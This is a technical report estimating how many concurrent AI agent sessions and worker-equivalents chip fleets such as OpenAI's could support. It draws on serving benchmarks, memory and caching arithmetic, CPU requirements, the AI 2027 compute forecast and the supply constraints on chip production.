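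When requests are longer, it also takes fewer users to fill the arithmetic units. Epoch AI finds that the limit falls from about 870 users to 130 at 25,000 tokens. The simplified formulas give a limit nearer 200.

At the end of 2025, about 760,000 of the H100e in OpenAI's fleet were probably running inference. If Blackwell chips provided 63% of that capacity, the same share as in the whole fleet, that would be about 190,000 chips. At the same rates, they could have produced roughly 1.1 billion output tokens a second with short requests, 330 million with average agent requests and 27 million with long ones. Those rates are for Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI guesses from API prices is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, so a fleet running GPT-5.5 would produce fewer tokens.

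### What caching changes

The estimate for long requests is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as a single exchange in which the model processes all its input from scratch, with no stored KV cache.

If 126,000 of the 128,000 input tokens are cached, prefill takes less than 3 milliseconds of ideal compute time per user instead of almost 90. Memory then becomes the limit, and the corrected figures give the following output.

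1. At 35 tokens a second per user, the rack has 28.6 milliseconds for each token.
2. The fixed delay takes 5 milliseconds, and reading the weights at 30% of peak bandwidth takes 2.9. That leaves 20.7 milliseconds for reading KV caches.
3. One user's cache is about 4.5 gigabytes and takes 0.026 milliseconds to read, so the rack can serve about 790 users.
4. Together they receive 790 × 35 = 28,000 tokens a second, nearly three times the 10,000 in the table.

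Speculative decoding would raise the result further. Without caching, a rack has to process every long input from scratch and spends most of its time on prefill, so caching saves a lot of time even though the rack uses its memory inefficiently.

The 790 caches fill 3.6 of the rack's 13.4 terabytes, and the weights fill another 0.5. The remaining memory could hold about 2,000 more caches for agents that are waiting for a tool. Kimi's compressed cache uses unusually little memory per token, and a model that stores more would run out of room sooner. Zhao and Liu point out that the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth and capacity varies greatly between agent uses and between model designs, so a chip that suits one agent may suit another badly.

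When the fast memory is full, an operator can move caches to the server's ordinary memory (DRAM) and fetch them back later. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a test on AMD's serving software in which the server reloaded a cache of 32,000 tokens in about 0.32 seconds, compared with about 2.5 seconds to compute it again.

### Replaying recorded agent sessions

Tests with fixed request lengths miss most of this, so two firms built benchmarks from recorded agent sessions. Both measure how well a system serves the agent, not whether the agent completes its task. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* makes this distinction explicitly.

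AA-AgentPerf came first, in June 2026. Artificial Analysis recorded agents running on open-weight models as they fixed problems in public code repositories, in sessions of up to 200 turns (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). The input to each request ranges from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and averages 27,000. The system under test may keep KV caches, use speculative decoding and run prefill and decode on separate chips, as commercial services do. Artificial Analysis checks accuracy so that operators cannot gain capacity by degrading the answers.

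The result is the largest number of agents that a system can serve at once while meeting set speed targets. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, three quarters of requests at the lowest tier must run at 20 tokens a second or faster, and 95% must receive their first token within 10 seconds. The middle tier requires 60 tokens a second and a first token within 5 seconds, and the highest requires 180 tokens a second and a first token within 3 seconds. The testing program doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the maximum.

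Nvidia published these results for its own chips:

| | GB300 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 |
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24 |

It is unclear which tier the figures belong to. In the same post, Nvidia puts the advantage per megawatt at "up to 20x" for the highest tier. It also lists the tiers at 30, 100 and 300 tokens a second, while Artificial Analysis lists them at 20, 60 and 180.

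The figures per megawatt also count only the power of the chip and its memory. Dividing one row by the other gives about 940 watts for a GB300 and 540 for an H200. Including a share of the server and network raises these to 2,090 watts per Blackwell and 1,450 per Hopper, so a megawatt would support about 28,000 agents on GB300s or 970 on H200s. Multiplying a data centre's power by 61,400 agents per megawatt would therefore overestimate its capacity by more than a factor of two, even before allowing for cooling.

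A rough comparison suggests the GB300 result is plausible. At 20 to 30 tokens a second each, 57.5 agents receive 1,150 to 1,725 tokens a second in total. Epoch AI's total for requests of 25,000 tokens works out to about 1,740 tokens a second per chip. The agreement is partly coincidental, since DeepSeek V4 Pro is a larger model than Kimi K2.6 and the replay benefits from caching.

AgentX, which SemiAnalysis released in August 2026, uses much longer contexts. Quilici and colleagues collected 393 sessions in which the firm's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They removed the content but preserved the pattern of repeated text. AgentX replays the requests on their original schedule. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000 tokens of input.

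AgentX plots a system's output against the speed each user receives and the wait for the first token. It sets no pass mark, so readers choose which point is acceptable. Quilici and colleagues expect most commercial agent services to keep the wait for the first token to 5 seconds or less for 90% of requests.

One comparison from AgentX shows how memory affects the number of sessions a server can handle. A server with eight B300 chips handled 384 sessions at once, and 91% of the input was already in its fast memory. A server with eight B200s handled 196 sessions, with only 73% of the input in fast memory and almost 20% fetched from DRAM. The B300 server could hold 43 million tokens of cache and the B200 server 22 million, about 112,000 tokens per session in both cases.

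A B300 has 50% more memory than a B200, but it can have twice as much left for caches, because a model's weights take up the same amount on both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights fill 800 gigabytes at half a byte each. That would leave about 740 gigabytes for caches on eight B200s with 192 gigabytes each, and about 1,500 on eight B300s with 288 each.

Software can change AgentX results as much as a new chip does:

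- On AMD's own serving engine, one fix raised the share of input that the system found in its cache from 5.6% to 96%. The engine had been discarding most of its matches because a small piece of related data was missing.
- A change in how the SGLang engine alternates between prefill and decode raised output by 141%. It also lengthened the median wait for a first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds, far beyond any AA-AgentPerf target.
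- AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on one measure of performance per dollar until 21 August 2026, when improvements to the vLLM engine put the B200 ahead.

Fast output can also be wrong. In one test described by Quilici and colleagues, a serving system found only 2 of 128 hidden facts because it was putting cached data in the wrong places. After the repair, it found all 128. A benchmark that measured only speed would have missed the fault, which is why both AA-AgentPerf and AgentX check accuracy.

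### Calculating agent capacity for all chips

Replays cover only the chips that someone has tested. In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which returns to calculation to compare a wider range of chips. The index uses a context of about 262,000 tokens, which is near the 90th percentile in AgentX and twice as long as the longest input in AA-AgentPerf.

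Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. These rates imply that the average H100e could serve about 1.8 times as many agents at the end of that year as at the start, so a fixed conversion from H100e to agents would soon be out of date.

Some of the detail is available only from the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. It gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth factor. This range covers uncertainty about the number and mix of chips, but not errors in the index itself. Blackwell chips made up 73% of agent capacity in mid-2026 and 50% of peak arithmetic. They therefore had 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of peak arithmetic as other chips.

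Growth is likely to slow, because most of the gain from replacing Hoppers with Blackwells happens only once. A GB300 scores about eight times as high as an H200 on the index, while Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, scores only 2.2 times as high as a GB300. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity.

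The index assumes that software gets the best possible performance from every chip. On Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the modelled throughput, which is plausible because it lies between the 30% of memory bandwidth and the 65% of arithmetic speed in the earlier calibration. An H200 may fall further short on Kimi K3. Quilici and colleagues report that the serving software's developers have done little to adapt the model to Hopper chips such as the H200.

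### Why the measures disagree

| | AA-AgentPerf | AgentX | Inference Performance Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical input | 27,000 tokens (mean) | 88,000 tokens (median) | 262,000 tokens |
| Repeated text | In the cache if the system has kept it | In the cache if the system has kept it | Always in the cache |
| Software | Tuned by Nvidia for the GB300, by Artificial Analysis for the H200 | Mostly public settings | Not considered |
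| GB300 compared with H200 | 41 times per chip, 24 times per megawatt | Up to 15 times per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, up to 80 times on Kimi K3 | 8 times per chip |

The AgentX ratios are Nvidia's own summary, and "up to" means that the company chose the most favourable point on each curve. On the index, a GB300's advantage per megawatt is about 5.5 times, using the watts per chip given earlier, which is smaller than its advantage per chip.

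Service targets account for some of the gap between old and new chips. An old chip that can barely reach the required speed has to serve very few agents at a time, so its result falls towards zero while the new chip's stays high. The gap is much smaller for slow background work. Large models also widen it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and does not fit on a server with eight B200s, and an H200 has even less memory. An operator has to spread the model over several servers, which requires software that few people have written for older chips.

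Tuning probably widens the gap further. Artificial Analysis warns that its H200 and MI355X results may have more room to improve, because its own staff configured those systems. SemiAnalysis mostly uses settings that any customer can download, and its *About InferenceX* criticises benchmarks whose participants submit software built for the test. But engineers from Nvidia, AMD and other companies now use AgentX to guide their work, and have made more than 70 changes to public serving software as a result. Most of these changes should also help real services, though a system tuned to 393 sessions from one firm may perform worse on other kinds of work.

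At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet had about 663,000 Hoppers and 448,000 Blackwells, and the Hoppers provided 37% of its H100e. The Hoppers would provide 16% of the fleet's capacity for agents if each Blackwell were worth eight Hoppers, and about 3% if each were worth 41. Neither ratio is exact for this fleet, which included H100s and B200s as well as the newer versions. The lower ratio seems better for estimating total capacity because an operator can give the older chips smaller models or slower work, although a user who needs a fast answer from a large model will get little from them.

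### The processors and memory that tools need

None of these measures includes the work of the agent's tools. AA-AgentPerf only simulates tool calls, with a median delay of one second that is the same for every system, according to Nvidia. Artificial Analysis plans to add a test of the CPUs that run the tools.

This assumption affects how many agents a chip can serve. Generating a 300-token answer at 20 tokens a second takes 15 seconds, so an agent whose tools take one second uses the model about 94% of the time. If its tools took 15 seconds, it would use the model half the time, and the same chip could serve almost twice as many agents if it had enough memory for their caches. Agents that run long test suites therefore need fewer AI chips per session but more CPUs.

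Companies that sell CPUs disagree about how many more CPUs agents need. Quartz (2026) reports AMD's claim that chatbots needed one CPU for every four or eight GPUs, while agents are moving towards one CPU per GPU. At 57.5 agents per chip, a rack of 72 GB300s serves 4,140 agents. If each agent keeps one CPU core busy for a tenth of the time, the agents need 414 cores, or about two 192-core processors. If each keeps four cores busy for half the time, they need 8,280 cores, or about 43 such processors. With processors of that size, AMD's one-to-one ratio would require even heavier use of tools.

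Tests of CPUs for agents are less developed than tests of AI chips. DeepInfra (2026), a cloud company that Nvidia gave early access to its Vera CPU, ran its own agent and recorded traffic on Vera and three competing chips. Within the same limits on response time and errors, Vera ran 256 agents on a fixed share of the processor, while the others ran 160 to 192. In DeepInfra's tests, Vera was also up to 2.2 times as fast as an AMD or Intel baseline at coordinating agents.

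An AMD technical brief, ITPro's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance*, reaches the opposite conclusion, estimating that AMD's 192-core processor has 2.37 times Vera's throughput in a rack limited to 100 kilowatts. Both results could be correct, because AMD added up the throughput of databases, web servers and similar programs across a full rack, while DeepInfra measured an agent on part of one processor. The brief also argues that CPU density limits how many agents a company can run, but that would be true only for agents whose tools do most of the computing.

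Arm has proposed a common method that would replay an agent's recorded actions so that every CPU does the same work, then check whether a faster CPU helps the agent finish its task. Arm reports twice the performance per rack of an AMD processor, but Tom's Hardware notes that this result comes from modelled racks. The measured lead per chip averaged 20%.

CPUs can also slow the model itself. Before each call, the server must convert the text into tokens, and a simple program reconverts the whole conversation each time. Quilici and colleagues describe a change to Nvidia's serving software that cut the average conversion time from 185 to 11 milliseconds by converting only the new text. In large systems, the program that sends each request to the chips holding its cache can become the bottleneck, because its work grows with the number and length of stored conversations. A faster version of that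 program raised output by 22% in a test with 512 sessions.

Such a system uses ordinary memory (DRAM) for KV caches and for the isolated environments in which agents run their tools. The AgentX tests set aside 3 terabytes per eight-chip server for KV caches, which would be 27 terabytes for 72 chips. At an assumed 4 gigabytes each, 4,140 tool environments would fill another 17 terabytes. An operator can run the tools on separate servers, which avoids the competition for memory but adds a network delay to every tool call.

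## Estimating how many agents the hardware could run

Researchers estimate how many agents could run by dividing the available hardware by what one agent needs. Their answers for similar amounts of hardware can differ by a factor of hundreds because they measure hardware in different units and define an agent differently. They use four main methods.

| Method | Quantity divided | Divided by | Main assumption |
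|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Operations per second | A human brain's estimated rate | An AI worker needs as much computing as a brain |
| Inference need | Operations per second | Operations per token × a person's tokens per second | A model's token is worth as much as a person's |
| Task tokens | Tokens produced per day | Tokens a model needs for a day of human work | The tested tasks resemble other work |
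| Memory | High-bandwidth memory | Memory per session | Memory runs out before anything else |

### Dividing computing speed by the needs of a brain or a model

In the Epoch AI study *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) compared the brain method with their own. They estimated OpenAI's inference capacity in autumn 2025 at 480,000 H100e, enough for about 10^25 operations a day, or 1.2 × 10^20 a second. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI could run roughly 100,000 digital workers.

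The figure of 10^25 operations allows for chips reaching only 5 to 30% of their peak speed during inference. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second at its peak, so an estimate based on peak speed would be nearly a million workers on the same chips. The brain's rate is also very uncertain. But the main weakness of the method is that current models don't need to do as much computing as a brain does to produce text.

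The inference-need method uses the computation a particular model needs instead of an estimate for the human brain. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 8.3 tokens a second. A copy of GPT-5 working at that pace would need 0.8 to 5 trillion operations a second, 200 to 1,200 times less than the brain estimate. The same chips could then run 23 to 140 million copies. Using typing speed instead, a little over 1 token a second, would make the number of copies about seven times higher, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of human benchmark.

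Forecasters who don't know how much hardware a future developer will have sometimes infer it from the size of a training run. Suppose a model takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train over 100 days and 10^12 operations to produce a token, figures close to public estimates for GPT-4.

1. The training cluster performs 2 × 10^25 ÷ 8.64 million seconds = 2.3 × 10^18 operations a second.
2. If it then runs the model, it produces 2.3 million tokens a second.
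3. At 8.3 tokens a second each, that is about 280,000 copies.

If the next model has ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data, training takes 100 times as many operations. To finish in the same 100 days, the cluster must be 100 times faster. Generating each token takes only ten times as many operations, so the cluster can run ten times as many copies. This calculation assumes that the developer stops training and that chips are as efficient in inference as in training. Chips are usually less efficient in inference because memory speed limits how fast they generate tokens.

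### Dividing tokens by the tokens a task needs

Denain and colleagues' main estimate starts from the number of tokens OpenAI produced in a day, which they calculated in two ways.

- **Hardware.** They estimated that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100e (90% interval 0.8 to 1.4 million) and used 44% of them for inference. At GPT-5's estimated cost per token, 10^25 operations a day would produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
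- **Usage.** ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, which suggests about 4 billion by September. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter for other companies' software that calls the model, GPT-5 produced about 20 trillion tokens a day.

Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would use about 240,000 tokens, so this would equal the daily work of about 80 million people. But a model may use far more tokens than a person to do the same job, which would make the number of worker-equivalents lower.

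Denain and colleagues therefore also used tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would supply 2.4 to 24 million worker-equivalents.

The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. But the study's subtitle gives "tens of millions", and its text describes the result as about 500 times the brain estimate of 100,000, while 7 million is only 70 times that estimate. A figure near 50 million would fit both descriptions, so they may come from an earlier version of the calculation.

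The task-based estimate is more convincing than the one based on thinking speed because it includes the tokens a model uses making mistakes and checking its work. But it is based on software tasks, and the ratio can be very different for other work. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would use in thought. These figures do not mean that GPT-5 could replace 7 million employees, since most jobs include tasks it could not do at all.

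Seven million may also be too high for agents, because the 19 trillion tokens came mostly from chat. Agents have longer contexts, so each output token takes more computation, even with caching. OpenAI was also using this capacity to answer its users.

OpenAI's inference capacity had grown to about 760,000 H100e by December 2025. Scaling the estimate in proportion gives 11 million worker-equivalents.

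### Counting chips by their memory

Li's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (October 2026) covers the whole world, while Denain and colleagues covered only OpenAI. The summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million concurrent agents using frontier models, the most capable available. Li derives the number of chips, in GB300-equivalents, from projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of HBM limits how many AI chips the industry can make. The number of agents per chip comes from serving benchmarks and the cost of an agent-hour.

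Li and Bye convert agents to workers by comparing only the hours they work. They count each agent as running nonstop, so 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

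If Li used the benchmark result of 57.5 DeepSeek agents per GB300, 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million GB300-equivalents, and the range for frontier models would work out to one to five agents per chip. Running a frontier model instead of DeepSeek would then reduce the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 58, which is more than the uncertainty in most counts of chips.

Revenue provides a rough check on these numbers. Li and Bye calculate that using 20% of the hardware to serve paying customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Pairing the lower revenue with the lower number of agents gives a price of about $45 per agent-hour, and pairing the two higher figures gives about $18. Customers would have to be willing to pay something like a professional's hourly wage for agents that run around the clock. At its recent fivefold growth, developers' revenue would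 reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, so running all these agents would require demand to grow much faster or prices to fall.

Memory capacity can also give a direct estimate of the number of sessions. The GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 could hold about 2,900 sessions of 128,000 tokens in memory, or 40 per chip, but only about 790 of them could generate text at once at 35 tokens a second. A chip may therefore hold several times as many sessions as it can serve at full speed. For models with larger caches, memory can be the tighter limit.

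### Agent sessions on OpenAI's fleet

AA-AgentPerf, the benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, can be used to estimate how many sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro OpenAI's inference capacity could run at the end of 2025. If all 760,000 H100e of that capacity were H200s, at 1.4 sessions each, they could run about 1.1 million sessions. If it were all GB300s, which count as 2.53 H100e each, there would be about 300,000 chips, and at 57.5 sessions each they could run about 17 million.

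The fleet was a mixture. About 190,000 Blackwells and 280,000 Hoppers were probably running inference. Worldwide, Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI's Blackwells had the same mix, and a GB200 served half as many sessions as a GB300, as the comparison of B200 and B300 servers in AgentX suggests, the total is:

- 106,000 GB200s × 28.75 = 3.0 million
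- 84,000 GB300s × 57.5 = 4.8 million
- 280,000 Hoppers × 1.4 = 0.4 million

That gives about 8 million sessions. OpenAI received its chips some months after Nvidia sold them, so it probably had fewer GB300s than this assumes. With none, the total would be about 6 million. The benchmark dates from June 2026, so the estimate is for the December fleet running later software.

The gap between 1.1 and 17 million comes mostly from service speed, memory and tuning. A GB300 runs 41 times as many sessions as an H200 in this test but has only 2.53 times its peak arithmetic speed, which leaves a factor of 16 that arithmetic speed doesn't explain. In Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, the ratio between the two chips is eight. If that ratio held for sessions, an all-H200 fleet would support 5.5 million and the gap would shrink to a factor of three.

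The number of agents a rack can run depends heavily on the speed each agent requires, as the calculation for Kimi K2.6 shows. At a context of 128,000 tokens, the rack spends 7.9 milliseconds per token on fixed delays and reading the weights, plus 0.026 milliseconds on each user's cache.

| Speed per agent | Time allowed per token | Time left for caches | Agents per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens/s | 50 ms | 42.1 ms | 1,600 |
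| 60 tokens/s | 16.7 ms | 8.8 ms | 340 |
| 180 tokens/s | 5.6 ms | None | 0 |

Speculative decoding would let the rack serve some agents at the highest speed. An older chip takes longer to read the weights, so the number of agents it can serve falls to zero at a lower speed.

The published counts of 1.4 and 57.5 agents are probably for AA-AgentPerf's lowest tier, 20 tokens a second per agent. At 180 tokens a second per agent, one chip would have to produce more than 10,000 tokens a second to serve 57.5 agents, about six times the 1,740 that Epoch AI calculated for average coding requests. Caching raises the achievable output, but a sixfold increase on a larger model seems unlikely.

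Running a frontier model instead of DeepSeek V4 Pro would reduce the 8 million sessions by a factor of 11 to 58, based on Li's two results, leaving between 140,000 and 720,000. That range is the better guide to how many of its best agents a company like OpenAI could run at once. The frontier model's size is still a guess, since leading developers do not publish it.

### From sessions to worker-equivalents

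A session can run all week and accomplish little. To convert sessions into worker-equivalents, multiply them by five factors:

worker-equivalents = sessions × (hours run per week ÷ 40) × share of time not waiting × speed × (success rate − review)

Speed is the number of hours of human work that a session attempts in one hour of activity. Review is the human time spent checking each hour of attempted work. Review is subtracted from the success rate because people have to check failed attempts too.

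**Speed.** At 20 tokens a second, a session writes 72,000 tokens an hour. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work on METR's tasks, so a session would do between 0.07 and 0.72 hours of human work per hour. Denain and colleagues priced those tokens as output. If the count also includes repeated input, a session would do more work per hour than this.

Other estimates of speed are much higher. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, estimates that the world's computing capacity could support 6.8 million digital employees, and that they could match the output of 68 million to 680 million people in writing code and documents. Being 10 to 100 times as fast as a person is plausible for how quickly a model writes, but probably too high for difficult tasks, where the model generates many more tokens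 than appear in the final answer. For work that involves clicking through desktop software, the analysis rates agents as no faster than people, and cites a finding that they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

An operator can make each agent faster by serving fewer agents at once. On the Kimi rack, tripling each agent's speed from 20 to 60 tokens a second cuts the number of agents by a factor of almost five, so total output falls by nearly 40%. Multiplying the largest number of agents by the highest speed would therefore count the same capacity twice.

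Most agents start when somebody gives them a task, so demand is lower at night and at weekends. If sessions ran only 40 working hours a week instead of all 168, their contribution would fall by a factor of 4.2.

**Waiting time.** AA-AgentPerf's sessions are almost always busy. Their simulated tools are fast, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* specifies that the metrics cover only periods when every agent is active. Real agents also wait for long test runs and for people to answer questions or give permission. This waiting hardly changes the total work done if the chip has enough memory to serve other sessions in the meantime, but reduces it if the memory is already full.

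The formula assumes that a human worker always succeeds, so it undervalues agents on tasks where people fail as often as agents do. On OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, the model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 72.7% of the time and people 72.4%, according to 01.me.

**Human review.** If an engineer needs 12 minutes to check an hour's worth of an agent's work, review time is 20% of the work time. Automated tests can reduce this to almost nothing for some programming tasks. A legal argument or a product design may take much longer to check. If checking takes as long as it would take a person to do the successful part of the work, the agent saves no time.

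The following table starts from 8 million sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's fleet. The middle values give 8 million × 3 × 0.8 × 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 2.4 million worker-equivalents. The speeds come from the METR tasks, while the values for hours, waiting, success and review are illustrative. Each row changes one factor and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Factor | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable | Worker-equivalents |
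|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1 million | 8 million | 17 million | 0.3–5.1 million |
| Hours per week | 40 | 120 | 168 | 0.8–3.4 million |
| Time not waiting | 50% | 80% | 95% | 1.5–2.9 million |
| Speed | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.7–6.9 million |
| Success rate | 50% | 70% | 90% | 1.4–3.4 million |
| Review | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1.0–3.1 million |

The result ranges from zero if every factor is unfavourable to about 42 million if every factor is favourable. It falls to zero when people spend as much time checking the agents' work as the successful work saves. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is too wide for a count of sessions alone to establish how much labour the hardware could supply.

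Even in the middle case, the agents would attempt 4.8 million worker-equivalents of work, and checking it at 20% review would occupy almost a million full-time employees.

If OpenAI used a frontier model, it could run 140,000 to 720,000 sessions, which would equal only 40,000 to 220,000 workers under the middle values. This estimate is probably too low, because a better model should succeed more often and need less review, and it might also use fewer tokens per task. The cheaper model can supply more labour on tasks that both models can do, but running more copies doesn't help with tasks it always fails.

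The number of agents at a fixed level of ability can also grow without new chips. According to Epoch AI's summary of its economic research, the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so the number of agents per chip has probably grown more slowly than the cost has fallen.

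Worker-equivalents are hardest to interpret when all the agents work on the same project. Phil Trammell argues in a report, summarised by Epoch AI, that the difficulty of dividing work among millions of virtual researchers and recombining the results could limit progress in automated AI research. Agents answering separate customer requests do not have this problem.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimated how many AI researchers a leading company could run by the end of 2027. Its summary gives about 1 million copies, each producing 500 words a second, which is 50 times human thinking speed. They would use 6% of the company's computing capacity. The detailed table for the same quarter lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. Measured in words, their total output is about 40% of what the summary implies.

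The forecast multiplies the world's stock of chips, the leader's share of it, the 6% used to automate research, and the memory and speed of future chips. Some of these inputs can now be compared with later estimates.

| Input | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million operating |
| World total, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 42 million sold by the end of September |
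| Leader's average capacity in 2025 | 1 million H100e | About 1.1 million at OpenAI |
| Leader's computing costs in 2025 | $12.5 or $16 billion, in different tables | About $16 billion at OpenAI |
| Share serving outside users in 2025 | 30% | About 44% at OpenAI |

AI 2027's hardware forecast was slightly low. It expected the world's stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, but the total sold tripled in 2025. For 2026, it expected the leading company to use an average of 4 million H100e. OpenAI would come close, at about 3.8 million, if its capacity quadrupled again during the year.

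AI 2027's forecast of how computing is divided fits the published data less well. It assigned 40% of OpenAI's 2024 capacity to training runs and 4% to research experiments. OpenAI's final training runs took about 7% of its computing budget that year, and most of the rest went to other research. The definitions differ, because AI 2027 counts work on models that OpenAI never released as training runs, but experiments almost certainly took more than 4%. No developer has published a figure to compare with the 6% for automated researchers.

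AI 2027 also assumed that the leading AI company would design its own inference chip, which OpenAI has since done. In the forecast, the company has 10,000 very large chips in late 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia lists its Rubin GPU at 288 gigabytes and 22 terabytes a second, so about 330,000 Rubins would provide the same total bandwidth with roughly half the memory. AI 2027 expected Nvidia's typical 2027 chip to have 768 gigabytes and 19.2 terabytes a second, but that was an "Ultra" version, so the comparison with the standard Rubin is not exact.

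In one worked case, AI 2027 assumed that a session uses 20,000 tokens of text and that the model needs 25 gigabytes of cache to hold them. Kimi K2.6 needs 0.7 gigabytes for the same amount, but real coding agents use much more text. The median request in AgentX had 88,000 tokens of input, which would take about 3 gigabytes on Kimi K2.6 and 110 on AI 2027's model.

Existing chips could plausibly run the number of copies AI 2027 predicted. One million H100e, the amount AI 2027 assigned to automated researchers, equals about 395,000 GB300s. At one to five frontier agents per chip, those GB300s could run 0.4 to 2 million copies, a range that includes both of AI 2027's figures. Whether the copies could do the work of superhuman researchers, as AI 2027 assumed, depends on progress in the models.

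The speed in AI 2027's table, 430 tokens a second, is much further from current practice. GPT-5.5's 30 to 35 tokens a second is less than a tenth of that. Artificial Analysis plans to test DeepSeek V4 Pro at no more than 180 tokens a second, though it plans to test gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model, at up to 2,000.

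## Projecting capacity through 2027 and to 2030

A forecast of computing capacity can start by multiplying two annual growth factors, one for companies' spending on AI chips and one for the computing power a dollar buys. This gives the growth in computing power sold. The industry can achieve that growth only if it has enough memory, packaging, wafers, electricity and finance, so the scarcest of these inputs sets the limit.

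### Spending times performance per dollar

The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending (capex), the money they put into buildings and equipment, by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an article from the US think tank CSIS, cites projections that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet will spend roughly $650 billion on AI data centres in 2026, up from $217 billion in 2024, an increase of 73% a year.

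Chips have historically provided about 30% more computing per dollar each year, which would make growth 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2 times a year. For chips sold from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI more recently estimated an annual improvement of 49% after adjusting for inflation (90% interval 36 to 66%), or 45% without the adjustment. Capex figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so 45% is the better rate to combine with them, which gives growth of 1.7 × 1.45 = 2.5 times a year. The computing power sold each quarter has also grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. This is only a partial check, because Epoch AI derives both the 45% and the measured growth from the same sales data.

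The method is less accurate for a single year. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips rose by 63% in 2025, from $120 billion to $196 billion, and a dollar bought 91% more performance. Together these figures imply that sales of computing capacity grew 3.1 times, but sales measured in H100e grew 2.7 times. Much of the gap comes from measuring performance in different ways. The performance data includes the GB300's fast 4-bit arithmetic, which in effect makes one GB300 equal to 3.8 H100s, while the 8-bit measure used for H100e makes it equal to 2.53.

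Performance per dollar also improves in jumps. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Growth in 2027 therefore depends on how soon Nvidia can deliver its Rubin chips in large numbers, and at what price.

Nvidia's forecast implies that spending will grow slightly faster than 70% a year. *NVIDIA Says Agentic AI Could Unlock $1 Trillion in Revenue* (Barrientos) reports that the company expects $1 trillion of revenue from AI chips through 2027. If that period starts in 2025, spending on all designers' chips would total $1.1 trillion if it grew 70% a year, and Nvidia would receive about $870 billion of that at its 2025 share of 79%. Nvidia has an interest in a high forecast, but it also sees its customers' orders before anyone else.

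Capex can rise a year or more before computing power does, because part of each year's spending pays for capacity that arrives later. The four largest companies' forecast capex for 2026 was about $600 billion when SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, discussed it in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He said a large part of Google's $180 billion would pay for deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, data-centre construction for 2027, and down payments on electricity. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has since raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

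### Advanced packaging

After a factory has made a processor, a step called packaging mounts it beside its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a common base. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, calls its version CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

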